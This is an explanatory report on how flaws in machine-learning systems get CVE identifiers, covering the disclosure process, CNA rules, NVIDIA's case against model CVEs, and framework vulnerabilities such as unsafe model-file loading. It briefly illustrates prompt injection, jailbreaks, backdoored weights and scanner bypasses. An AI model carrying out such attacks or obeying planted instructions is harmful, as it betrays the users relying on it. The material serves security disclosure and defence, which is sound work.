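# How machine-learning vulnerabilities reach the public record, and which ones do not

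## From a researcher's report to a public record

The public record of security vulnerabilities consists of published entries that people can cite when they discuss a defect in a particular product. Its core is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, where each CVE record gives one publicly disclosed vulnerability a unique identifier. Vendors and software projects also publish security advisories, which describe a vulnerability, the versions it affects and the fix. Some organizations coordinate disclosure between several vendors and publish notes on the cases they handle. Databases copy CVE records and add information to them. The best known is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs.

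Separate organizations, rather than one central office, assign CVE identifiers and write the records on the CVE list, each within a scope approved by the CVE Program (*CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, 2026). These CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, are often vendors covering their own products. Others are open-source foundations, national response teams, research groups and companies that run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for valid reports. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) counted more than 530 CNAs.

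Vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems are reported and recorded through the same process as those in other software. This process suits some machine-learning failures far better than others, and works most smoothly for ordinary coding mistakes.

### One invented report, from finding to catalog

This example is invented. ExampleServe is an open-source model server, a program that loads a trained model from a file and uses it to answer other programs' requests. A security researcher testing version 2.6 notices that the server accepts a model file format that can contain executable code, and that it runs this code when it loads a file. Anyone with permission to upload a model could take over the machine. At this point nothing is public, and every decision is the researcher's, including whether to tell anyone.

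She chooses coordinated disclosure, which means she will report the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after an agreed time. ExampleServe keeps its code on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and its maintainers have switched on GitHub's private reporting form. According to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, a reporter must by default supply a summary, the details, a proof of concept (a demonstration that the defect is real) and a statement of impact, and maintainers can require more. The form also has an optional box for people who used AI to find or write up the flaw. GitHub limits reporters whom a project has not marked as trusted to five reports a day to any one repository. Without the form, she would have had to follow the project's security policy or open an issue asking for a private contact. Such an issue is immediately visible to everyone, so GitHub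 advises reporters not to describe the bug in it.

The maintainers now assess the report by reproducing the behavior on a test machine and tracing it back to version 2.0. They could have decided it was not a vulnerability, for instance because only administrators can upload models and administrators can already run code on the machine. If the researcher doesn't pursue a report rejected this way, the public never hears of it.

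In this case, the maintainers accept the finding and write a fix in a temporary private fork, a hidden working copy of the code. The researcher may propose changes there, but only a maintainer can merge them into the project. Version 2.7 will reject model files that contain code.

Before releasing the advisory, a maintainer asks GitHub, which is a CNA, for a CVE identifier. Review usually takes 72 hours, according to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*. If the advisory qualifies, GitHub reserves an identifier and publishes the CVE details only after the maintainers have made the advisory public. GitHub cannot assign identifiers for projects that another CNA covers. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that 91–94% of requests receive an identifier. ExampleServe receives CVE-1900-10001, whose prefix the CVE Program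 sets aside for examples.

A project with no CNA to turn to would go to MITRE, the program's secretariat and one of its CNAs of last resort. The requester must identify what the vulnerability affects, categorize it, and state a good-faith belief that it is unique and valid. MITRE checks "to the extent practical" for reasonable evidence and for public disclosure of the essential details, and it leaves coordination to the discoverer and the supplier. So the closest technical examination usually takes place inside the project, before anything is public, and people who handle the report later work mainly from what the project and the researcher tell them.

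The maintainers release version 2.7 and publish the advisory, which has a title, a description of the impact and any workarounds, and a list of affected packages and versions. Anyone can read its current text and the names of people who have accepted credit. GitHub notes that only collaborators can read the discussion behind it, so an outsider learns which versions are unsafe but not how the two sides argued about severity. GitHub also urges maintainers to name a fixed version, because otherwise Dependabot, its service for warning projects about vulnerable components, sends an alert with no safe version to move to.

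Then comes the CVE record. GitHub, as the CNA, has 72 hours from disclosing the identifier to publish it, and the record must cite at least one public source besides itself. The advisory serves that purpose. ExampleServe's record would contain roughly this:

| Part of the record | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-10001 |
| Supplier and product | ExampleServe project, ExampleServe |
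| Affected versions | 2.0 through 2.6 |
| Fixed version | 2.7 |
| Type of weakness | Deserialization of untrusted data (rebuilding program objects from a file without checking what the file contains) |
| Description | A user who can upload model files can run code on the server |
| Public reference | The project's security advisory |

The NVD adds a record once it is public; reserved identifiers do not appear there. NIST's staff then "enrich" some records, which, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, means adding a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a weakness type, standardized product names and labels on the reference links. NIST used to aim to enrich every record, but NIST (2026) announced that from April 15, 2026 it would enrich only those meeting certain criteria, and would no longer routinely add its own severity score where the CNA had supplied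 one. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), priority goes to vulnerabilities that are on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, affect federal systems, or are in software the government classes as critical. A vulnerability in a small project like ExampleServe would probably meet none of these criteria. Its NVD entry would be marked "Not Scheduled" and would show any severity score and weakness type that the project and GitHub had supplied.

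Other catalogs reuse the material. Curators at GitHub match the advisory to the right package, compare the stated versions with the release history, look for duplicates, and check the classification and score before they list it as reviewed. For many small projects, this second check may be the only one by an outsider. The editors of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of weakness, can cite a real vulnerability as an "observed example" of a type. Cisco reported new AI-related examples under SQL injection, path traversal and code injection, all long-familiar kinds of coding mistake.

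There are also catalogs devoted to AI. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) sort them by what they collect. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) holds weaknesses that contributors submit, and its categories include plain software vulnerabilities, so someone could enter the ExampleServe defect there. Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten separate reports. MITRE ATLAS describes the methods attackers use against AI systems, so it would cover the malicious model file as a technique. The AI Incident Database collects harms and near-harms, so it would have nothing to list until someone attacked an ExampleServe installation.

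### Three places where a weakness can sit

ExampleServe's defect is a software flaw, meaning a defect in the code that trains, loads, serves or calls a model. It is in the loading and serving code, and would be there whichever model the file contained. A developer can identify the faulty lines and replace them.

An application built on the model can be at fault even when the server running the model is sound. Some of these applications are agents, which let the model take actions such as sending mail or running commands. Suppose an agent summarizes a user's incoming mail and also has permission to forward it. If a stranger's message can trigger the forwarding, the developer can remove that permission or require the user's approval. Part of the cause remains in the model, which does not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads, but the application determines what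 damage follows.

The remaining place a flaw can be is the model's learned parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model-level flaw comes from what the model has learned, while the surrounding code works as intended. One of the AVID reports that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce is about a program that rates text as positive or negative. It gave biased ratings to a neutral sentence about where a film was shot, and the original complaint named India and Iraq as the countries. No single number in the model is the mistake. Its developers can retrain it or add a filter and then test again, but they can't test every sentence.

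How often each place is at fault depends on what one counts. Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the CVE Program, record its AI working group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks on AI systems that put 53.6% at the model level, 35.2% at the data level and 11.2% at deployment. The two do not really conflict, because the working group was drafting guidance on when a vulnerability in an AI-enabled product should get an identifier, while the 500 attacks came from a dataset about adversarial methods. But a person who knows AI security only from product vulnerabilities will have a different picture of it from a person who knows the attack literature.

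### The attacks by name

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. For example, a spammer respells the words of an advertisement until the mail filter lets it through. The filter's code has no bug, and the spammer does not change it.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the training data or the weights. If the same spammer opens hundreds of mail accounts and uses them to mark his own advertisements "not spam", a filter that learns from users' clicks will start letting those advertisements through. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a door camera might otherwise recognize faces correctly but admit anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses.

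Two further attacks take information out of a model. Extraction is copying a model through its answers, as when a firm sends a rival's paid translation service a great many sentences and trains its own system on the replies. Inference, in this report's sense, is learning about the training data from a model's answers. Somebody might question a clinic's diagnostic model to work out whether a neighbor's medical file was among the records used to build it. (In everyday machine-learning usage "inference" also means simply running a trained model.)

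Prompt injection and jailbreaks mostly affect language models, and people often confuse them. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in white text on a white page that tells the employer's screening assistant to rank the application first. The victim is the employer, who is using the assistant in good faith. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the rules with input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A mild example is a pupil whose AI homework tutor will not write essays, and who gets one by asking for a play in which a character reads an essay aloud.

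Evasion, extraction, inference and jailbreaks can all succeed against a model whose surrounding code has no defects. Poisoning can too, though a software flaw such as ExampleServe's may let the attacker reach the weights. Prompt injection usually causes harm through an application, because planted text matters most when the model can access private data or has permission to act.

### Vulnerability, weakness, flaw and incident

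The people who run these channels use four words in overlapping ways, and the choice of word affects which reports they accept.

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes a broader phrase about conditions or behaviors that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A weakness, in the CWE sense, is the general type. "Deserialization of untrusted data" is a weakness, and its occurrence in ExampleServe 2.0 through 2.6 is a vulnerability. Others use the terms more loosely. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes NIST definitions under which a vulnerability is itself a weakness in a system that someone could exploit.

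"Flaw" is the widest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. The wording is close to the second half of the CVE definition, except that the policy does not have to be about security. The term therefore covers the biased film ratings, which nobody needs to exploit and which threaten no one's data, and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to a user who asked an honest question.

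Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. The AI Incident Database also counts near-harms as incidents, and it files harms that people only anticipate as "issues". ExampleServe has a vulnerability from the day its developers release version 2.0, but there is no incident unless someone exploits it. An incident can also come first, as when a self-driving car injures a pedestrian before anyone has identified a flaw that explains it. Vulnerabilities and incidents therefore have different reporting forms, and some of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept only one or the other.

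### What a record presupposes

The ExampleServe vulnerability passed easily from one stage to the next because ExampleServe was a named product with numbered versions, and its maintainers had something specific to change and the authority to change it.

The CVE Program requires every record to identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected. Some language model failures are hard to record this way because the same input can work against systems from many developers. The affected version can also be hard to identify. Longpre and colleagues point out that a single name such as Claude can refer to different systems, depending on the model family, the version, the mode and whether the user reaches it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A record can use dates where version numbers are missing, but the reporter has to know which combination was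 running at the time.

It matters who owns the affected product because the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the application, and each can plausibly regard a bad answer as the responsibility of one of the others.

The CVE Program tells CNAs that they should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, but it counts vulnerabilities as separate only if each can be fixed independently. A programmer can usually tell whether two bugs in a file loader meet that test by reading the code, but when a single round of retraining might stop two jailbreaks, nobody can tell whether they do until the retraining is over.

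## The rules that decide whether an AI flaw gets a CVE identifier

A CNA that receives a report first decides whether a vulnerability exists, then whether to assign an identifier. The CVE Program's operational rules govern both decisions. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on August 25, 2026. In these rules, MUST marks an obligation, SHOULD a recommendation, and MAY an option. Most of the provisions that matter for machine learning are recommendations, so two CNAs can follow the rules and still reach different decisions on the same report.

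### Deciding whether a vulnerability exists

Model-level flaws fit more easily under the part of the CVE definition about violating a security policy than under the other part, because a reporter can describe a behavior without finding the defect that causes it. But the policy has to be identifiable. At a CVE Program workshop for CNAs, the program's AI Working Group observed that providers of language models are generally not specific about what their models will not generate (CVE Program, 2024). A tester can check a bank's promise that its assistant will never show one customer's balance to another, but a developer's promise of a "helpful" assistant is too vague to check.

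Behavior without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which excludes the biased film ratings described earlier. The working group also discussed language models that write insecure code. According to the workshop notes, poor responses do not receive CVE identifiers.

Under the CVE rules, evading an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Any learned filter is imperfect in this sense, since its developers accept some rate of error when they release it. A spammer who gets past a mail filter by respelling his advertisements therefore usually hasn't revealed a vulnerability in it. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because one CNA could treat a model's trained refusals as an imperfect mitigation, while another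 could treat them as the closest thing the model has to a security policy.

If a supplier says that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but the rules don't recommend agreeing when a supplier says its product has none. If a CNA cannot decide after a good-faith effort whether a model-level flaw or other issue is a vulnerability, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under a common name.

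### Assigning the identifier

Once a CNA has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, it should assign an identifier if the vulnerability is public or soon will be and the product falls within the CNA's scope. It must not base the decision solely on the type of technology, and the rule lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. This requirement dates from version 4.0 of the rules, published in 2024. Workshop notes from that year describe the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", but add that CNAs keep their discretion. A CNA can still reject a report about a model because it decides the behavior is not a vulnerability, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether that judgment or the type of technology determined the outcome.

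A flaw can get a CVE identifier even if customers cannot install the product. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the flaw's record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" but is otherwise ordinary. CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, which excludes a laboratory's internal models.

Suppose a researcher gets a company's hosted assistant to reveal other customers' files. The company is a CNA for its own products and has the right of first refusal, so she must contact it before anyone else can assign a CVE identifier. The company replies that the model is working normally and that there is no vulnerability. If her finding is still private, she must then use the CVE program's dispute process.

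If the finding is already public, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that supervises a group of CNAs. This also happens if the company has announced in advance that it will not assign an identifier, or does not answer within 72 hours. The Root must judge for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. A researcher who has not made the finding public has to start a dispute to bring in a second decision-maker.

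CVE Board minutes describe a process nicknamed "Dibs" for public vulnerabilities that several CNAs each think belong to another CNA. According to the minutes, the process had coordinated more than ten cases. AI products seem likely to need it because many companies can be involved between a model's training and the application a customer buys.

### When the parties disagree

Any party may dispute a decision that a vulnerability exists, the assignment of a CVE identifier, or the content of a record. Under a version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* that predates a July 2025 update, the CNA responsible for the record first considers the reasons for the dispute and may change the record. A party that is still dissatisfied can appeal to the Root, then to the top-level Root above it, and possibly to a council of Roots. If the dispute is valid but the CNA will not change the record,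 a CNA of last resort adds the tag DISPUTED. The current operational rules require an explanation alongside the tag.

A supplier has little power to keep a record off the list. According to the workshop notes, the program has no mechanism to block an assignment, and if a CNA declines to write a record, someone else can write it and the CNA can then dispute it. The CVE Board's minutes describe a roughly similar case, in which a vendor CNA and a second CNA, acting for a researcher, disagreed about whether a report described a vulnerability. The second CNA took the matter to MITRE, and the disputing CNA eventually published a record.

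Disputed CVE records usually stay on the list. *All American CVE Rejects*, an analysis by the security company runZero, found that about 85% of the records marked as disputed after publication in its 2025 data stayed on the list with the tag, and CNAs ultimately rejected only 18. At its meeting of October 1, 2025, the CVE Board discussed whether a group with several perspectives should make final decisions on such cases. Others at the meeting preferred to keep both sides visible and let readers judge for their own circumstances. For a model-level flaw, a permanent disputed record would at least keep the product's name, the claim and the supplier's objection in one place.

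### What changed from version 4.0 to 4.2.0

Version 4.1.0 (May 2025) mostly clarified how to treat products that no longer receive support. It also required suppliers that are CNAs to cite the relevant CVE identifiers in their advisories, which had previously been only a recommendation. The changes in version 4.2.0 bear more directly on AI. The table compares version 4.2.0 with the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.0*, except in the row on default settings, where the earlier wording comes from version 4.1.0.

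| Subject | Earlier wording | Version 4.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a detector | Not a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails | Not a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability |
| Insecure default settings | Should count as vulnerabilities | Should still count, with tests for surprising behavior and direct exploitation; a CNA may exclude well-documented, widely known defaults |
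| Refusal to assign before publication | The requester must use the dispute process | The dispute process applies when the CNA denies that a vulnerability exists; if it only declines to assign, the matter can go to another CNA |
| Requesting an identifier | No rule against restrictive terms | A CNA must offer a way to ask without terms that hinder assignment or publication, or lose its right of first refusal |
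| Type of weakness | Required | The CNA may leave it open while it cannot determine the type |

Under the 4.0 wording, a missed detection could count as a vulnerability if the vendor had claimed the product would catch it. If the maker of a malware classifier advertised that it caught a particular pattern, a researcher who got that pattern past it had a plausible case for a CVE identifier. The new examples depend on how the technique works and no longer mention the vendor's claims. Both versions introduce the exceptions with "for example", so a CNA could still accept such a report, but the new wording offers less support for doing so.

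The guidance on default settings may matter more for model servers and agents. An agent that runs commands by default without asking its user could meet the test for surprising behavior. Its supplier might answer that the manual explains this and that everyone who uses agents knows it. Under 4.2.0, a CNA may accept that answer only if the default is consistently well documented and widely known.

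No entry in the revision history is specific to AI. The CVE Program says that a separate pilot, in which AI companies act as CNAs, adds to these rules without replacing them.

### The working group's draft playbook

The CVE Program's AI Working Group began in August 2024, according to Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran. By October, the group's open questions included what it means for a model to have a vulnerability and whether command injection is in scope when a model that works as intended introduces it. The program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record a board member's concern in December that, without clear guidelines, outside organizations might decide the scope of AI identifiers themselves and do so inconsistently.

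The group surveyed its members on which cases they would give an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The members had volunteered to work on the question, so CNAs with less interest in AI would probably not have agreed more closely.

According to Keller, the group proposed early on to separate prompt injections that amount to bypassing a detector, which would generally get no identifier, from those that produce a classic security weakness such as exposure of personal data. For example, hidden text in a web page that gets past an assistant's filter and makes the assistant write its summary in rhyme is a bypass. If the same text makes the assistant send the user's address book to a stranger, it is a data exposure, even though plain language caused it.

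In January 2025 the CVE Board expected a document from the group to guide what the program told CNAs. By October 1 there was a draft playbook for organizations that release AI-enabled products. It focused on prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, the kind of defect ExampleServe had. Board members had not yet decided between a white paper and a blog post. They discussed the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits differ, and supported adding case studies to the program's website.

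It is unclear whether the group has since published a final version. The two subjects it chose are the ones where a product outside the model is easiest to name. The group considers most issues to arise in applications of models, but it leaves the rest undecided. A CNA still has to apply the general rules to a perturbed image or a model that reproduces its training data.

### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

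NVIDIA makes the fullest argument for keeping models out of the CVE list in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It sorts most proposed model CVEs into three groups. Some are flaws in the software that wraps or serves the model, such as insecure session handling, and NVIDIA argues that the identifier should go to that software. Others involve tampered weights, poisoned datasets or compromised repositories, which NVIDIA would mostly track through supply-chain security. The rest describe statistical behavior, including memorized training data, bias and susceptibility to adversarial inputs, which NVIDIA considers inherent properties of models that application designers have to manage.

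NVIDIA decides each case by asking two questions. The first is whether the model failed to perform its intended function and that failure breached a security property. The second is whether the issue is unique to this model instance, so that a CVE identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases.

NVIDIA compares extraction and inference attacks on models to blind SQL injection, an attack on applications that pass a visitor's text into a database query without cleaning it. The attacker submits a long series of crafted inputs and works out secret data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that gave the attacker such direct access. NVIDIA argues that in extraction and inference attacks, the model likewise works normally, but the service around it fails to limit queries or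 exposes too much detail in the answers.

#### An unsafe model-file loader

ExampleServe's flaw is easy to classify. The weights did not cause it, so the answer to both questions is no for the model, and the CVE identifier goes to the server. NVIDIA, the working group and the CVE rules all support this conclusion.

The rules also determine how many identifiers to assign. If several servers are vulnerable because they share the code of one loading library, they share one identifier. If they are vulnerable because they use the same file format, each server gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that format; otherwise, a single identifier covers the problem.

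#### A perturbed image

An attacker might slightly alter a stop sign so that a car's road-sign classifier reports a speed limit but people notice nothing. NVIDIA uses this example and says that the model "applies its parameters as trained". But NVIDIA's question was about the intended function, and nobody intended the classifier to misread stop signs. ExampleServe also ran its code exactly as written, and no CNA would accept that as a defense.

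A programmer can say what a file loader should refuse to do, but a classifier's developers may have promised only a certain accuracy on ordinary photographs. Misclassifying an altered sign could then be one of the errors they had already accepted, and whether the model failed its intended function depends on what they said it was for.

Whether a flaw counts as unique depends on the report. "This classifier can be fooled" is true of classifiers generally, and NVIDIA is right that an identifier would add nothing. But if one printed pattern made version 3 of a classifier misread most stop signs, and version 4 resisted it, an operator with version 3 in its vehicles would want to know. The reporter would need more evidence than a single picture, because an issue in a machine-learning model has to meet thresholds of statistical validity, as *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out.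 The standard in the CVE rules is "reasonable evidence," with no specified error rate.

When Microsoft (2023) introduced its AI categories, it listed input perturbation as a type of vulnerability, whereas NVIDIA regards it as ordinary model behavior. Microsoft grouped it with attacks that manipulate a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. Microsoft was classifying reports for its own use, so the listing does not commit it to a CVE record for every altered image.

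#### A backdoored weight file

The answer to both questions is yes for the door camera that admits anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. It fails at its purpose of keeping strangers out, and the glasses work as a trigger because someone tampered with this particular weight file. An identifier would help owners check whether they have the bad file and replace it with a clean one.

NVIDIA's only exception is for deliberately backdoored weights. It accepts that these are discrete and trackable and "may warrant CVE-level tracking", though it adds that supply-chain checks are often the better remedy. Under the CVE rules, a CNA MAY treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, and the examples include backdoors and supply-chain compromises. The rules therefore don't exclude tampered weights from getting an identifier just because the tampering is a supply-chain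 issue.

The permission most clearly covers an attacker who alters a reputable model. Someone who trains a malicious model from scratch and uploads it under a new name has not obviously modified a product. Under the nearest rule, general-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability, but model weights are not quite code. Backdoors that researchers plant in a published model to teach or to test a defense cannot receive identifiers. In the remaining cases, two CNAs can treat identical files differently because the rule uses the word MAY.

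### Testing the reasons for withholding an identifier

NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition describes a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It omits the part of the definition that covers behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. This omission matters for statistical behavior because a model can violate a policy while doing what it was trained to do. For example, a hospital may have a policy that its model must not reveal patients' records, and the model may recite one it learned in training. According to the working group's workshop notes, a language model that violates such a policy "could warrant a CVE assignment".

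A type of flaw can be common to all models and still have distinct instances. Buffer overflows are common in C programs, but each gets its own record because it sits in a particular product. The severity of a given weakness also differs between models. NVIDIA attributes leaks of training data partly to overfitting, where a model learns its examples too closely, and recommends differential privacy as a mitigation "at the system level". But developers commonly apply differential privacy during training, by adding noise as the weights are learned. Two models trained on the same medical files can therefore leak very different amounts, and fixing the worse one may require retraining it.

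A flaw that affects every implementation can still qualify for a CVE identifier. The file-format rule that applied to ExampleServe covers any shared functionality or specification, and provides for a single identifier when there is no secure way to use it. The rules also cite CVE-2004-2761, a record about the MD5 hash algorithm, as an example of how growing computing power can make an old algorithm insecure. MD5 is a mathematical procedure that many products use, and nobody could have patched it. But unlike "machine-learning models", it is a specific, named procedure.

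This rule also limits the SQL analogy. A developer can use a SQL database securely by keeping commands separate from the visitor's text, so it makes sense to blame each application that does not. The developer of an agent that reads mail has a partial equivalent, which is to remove the agent's permission to forward messages. It is much less clear what the developer of a car should do about a sign classifier that misreads altered signs. NVIDIA says the application should detect or limit adversarial queries. If no application can do so reliably, blaming the application does not give its developer a way to fix the flaw.

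The lack of a patch is a weak reason to refuse an identifier, though it does make the resulting record less useful. NVIDIA says that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the CVE rules do not make assignment depend on a fix, and they recommend identifiers even for products whose suppliers have stopped issuing fixes. When a CNA cannot tell whether two issues can be fixed independently, it should assign one identifier to both. A CNA could handle two jailbreaks this way if it had already decided that they were vulnerabilities.

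NVIDIA's remaining objection is that records for models would add noise without giving anyone something to act on. Yet the rules recommend disclosure and an identifier if a vulnerability either could cause significant harm or requires others to act or assess their risk. Microsoft already publishes records for critical flaws in its cloud services that require no action from customers, and Google had adopted a similar practice, according to the Board's notes for December 2024. Keller says that without identifiers, findings scatter across blogs and individual advisories, and security teams struggle to recognize duplicates. Zafran sells software for managing such findings, so it has an interest in making this complaint, but anyone who has to compare two reports of the same attack does face this difficulty.

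Giving every new wording of a jailbreak its own entry would also cause problems, because people who rely on the list to schedule repairs would have to read many near-identical records that gave them little more to repair. NVIDIA is right at least to ask for something specific to a model, and a report can provide that by naming the version, the policy the behavior broke and how often it did so.

*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, instead calls for new AI vulnerability standards and for integrating them into trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program. New standards could fill gaps in how the present rules cover models, for example by establishing what evidence shows a statistical failure. The program could adopt such standards, because its rules require it to consider whether to update its guidance if a consensus develops around a "Vulnerability-like"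 issue.

### Weakness types for AI, and what they cannot replace

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) seems like the natural place for a problem common to a whole class of systems. According to Cisco, version 4.15 of the list added CWE-1426 and updated CWE-1039, both of which relate to AI.

CWE-1039 covers automated recognition systems that do not adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to their input, the weakness behind the misread stop sign. CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers products that use a generative model's output without checking it properly. CWE-1427 covers products that build a language model's prompt from outside input and fail to neutralize instructions hidden in it. These last two entries describe failures in the product around the model.

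The boundaries between these weakness types are still rough. According to the guidance for CWE-1427, which CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page reproduces, another type may fit better when the core concern is jailbreaking, or when the prompt was built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, such as a web page where an attacker planted text. A person classifying a prompt injection therefore has to know how the text reached the model, which an outside reporter may not know. The working group raised a similar question about CWE-1426 in 2024, asking whether "unintended access to reasoning" should qualify for an identifier.

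A flaw can match a CWE type and still not get a CVE record. CWE-1039 describes evasion well enough, but a CNA must still find a vulnerability in a particular product, and the rule on imperfect detection may prevent that.

A weakness type also can't replace a record of a specific vulnerability. GCVE's *CWE 1427* page lists a vulnerability in GitLab EE, a platform for managing software projects, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The affected versions start at 16.0, and the fixes are in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The record rates the severity at 6.4 out of 10 and credits a researcher who reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty. An administrator can compare those version numbers with her own installation and decide whether to upgrade. From CWE-1427 alone, she would learn only that products which build prompts from outside input can have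 this problem.

Since version 4.2.0 of the rules, a CNA that cannot yet determine the type of weakness may publish the record without it and add it later, but the record must still name a product.

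## CVE records for machine-learning frameworks and model servers

Machine-learning frameworks are among the easiest AI products to name in a CVE record. PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras are libraries for building, training and running models. Ray, which the company Anyscale maintains, spreads training and other work over many machines. These projects have public code, numbered releases and maintainers, so a defect in one can follow much the same path as the invented ExampleServe flaw.

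Many of the defects are of kinds also found in other software. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) drew on 854 machine-learning repositories and found that denial of service (making a program crash or hang), improper input validation and buffer overflows came up most often.

### Model files that run code

Sharing a trained model requires saving it to a file, and some file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. PyTorch uses pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file describes how to rebuild the saved objects, and the description can include function calls. Loading a malicious file may therefore run an attacker's code before anyone queries the model.

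PyTorch's loading function has a setting, `weights_only=True`, that restricts what the loader will rebuild. CVE-2025-32434 records a failure of that restriction. *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, an entry in OSV, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, reproduces the original report. The reporter noted that PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe and that people relied on it for that reason, then demonstrated that a file could still run code with the setting on.

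The same restricted loader led to another record, CVE-2026-24747, in January 2026. The loader did not validate its input properly, so a hostile file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, which reflects what could happen to someone who loads such a file. Debian, a version of Linux, was deciding whether the flaw justified a security update of its own, and its *CVE-2026-24747* page labels the flaw a "Minor issue". The page lists the PyTorch packages in two released versions of Debian as still vulnerable, although PyTorch 2.10.0 contains a fix.

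Keras, a simpler interface to TensorFlow, lets developers include Python code in a model as a "Lambda layer". The code is saved with the model and can run on the machine of anyone who loads it. Versions before 2.13 did not check for Lambda layers. Since 2.13, Keras has by default blocked them when loading files in its newest format, but it does not check for them in files in the older formats.

Google considered the issue sufficiently covered by TensorFlow's documentation and therefore not a vulnerability. CERT/CC published a note with an identifier, CVE-2024-3660, anyway, so that users would have something to act on. CERT/CC based its decision on the difference between an explicit and an implicit security policy, which also appears in the CVE definition. TensorFlow's explicit policy is that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. But many newcomers download models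 from public hubs and may assume that a model loaded with a trusted library will only compute predictions. The machine-readable version of the note lists Google's products as "known not affected", so a tool that reads only that field would miss the problem described in the text.

An attacker can also misuse a model format without exploiting a defect. The security company JFrog points out that a model in TensorFlow's older SavedModel format can contain operations that read and write files, which could leak data or overwrite files when someone loads the model. *My model is malware to you* (2025) systematically analyzes TensorFlow functions that attackers could abuse in this way. These functions work as intended, so a researcher who finds another has no obvious claim to a CVE identifier.

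Some users scan model files before loading them. The Hacker News reported that JFrog had found ways to get malicious files past Picklescan, which checks pickle files for suspicious function calls. Under the CVE rules on imperfect detection, a bypass like this is most likely to receive a CVE identifier if it results from a specific bug in how Picklescan reads a file.

### Memory errors in tensor operations

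A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is its size in each dimension. For speed, a framework's Python functions pass tensors to compiled code, which uses the shape and other arguments to work out where in memory to read and write. If the code does not check these values first, an invalid value can make it read or write outside the tensor's memory. The program may then crash, or it may reveal or overwrite other data.

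Two typical TensorFlow records appear in GitLab's *TensorFlow has segfault in array_ops.upper_bound*. The first concerns an operation that resizes a list of tensors. If the new size is given as an array instead of a single number, an internal check fails, which an attacker can use to cause a denial of service. The maintainers fixed the problem for version 2.11 and planned to add the fix to three older versions. The second concerns pooling, which shrinks a tensor by summarizing neighboring values. An illegal pooling ratio let the user access memory that should have been off limits, which could crash the program or let an attacker run code.

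A more recent PyTorch flaw involved Inductor, the compiler that turns a model into faster code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-208* (2025), a buffer overflow occurred in version 2.7.0 when Inductor compiled a model that combined a convolution with certain other operations.

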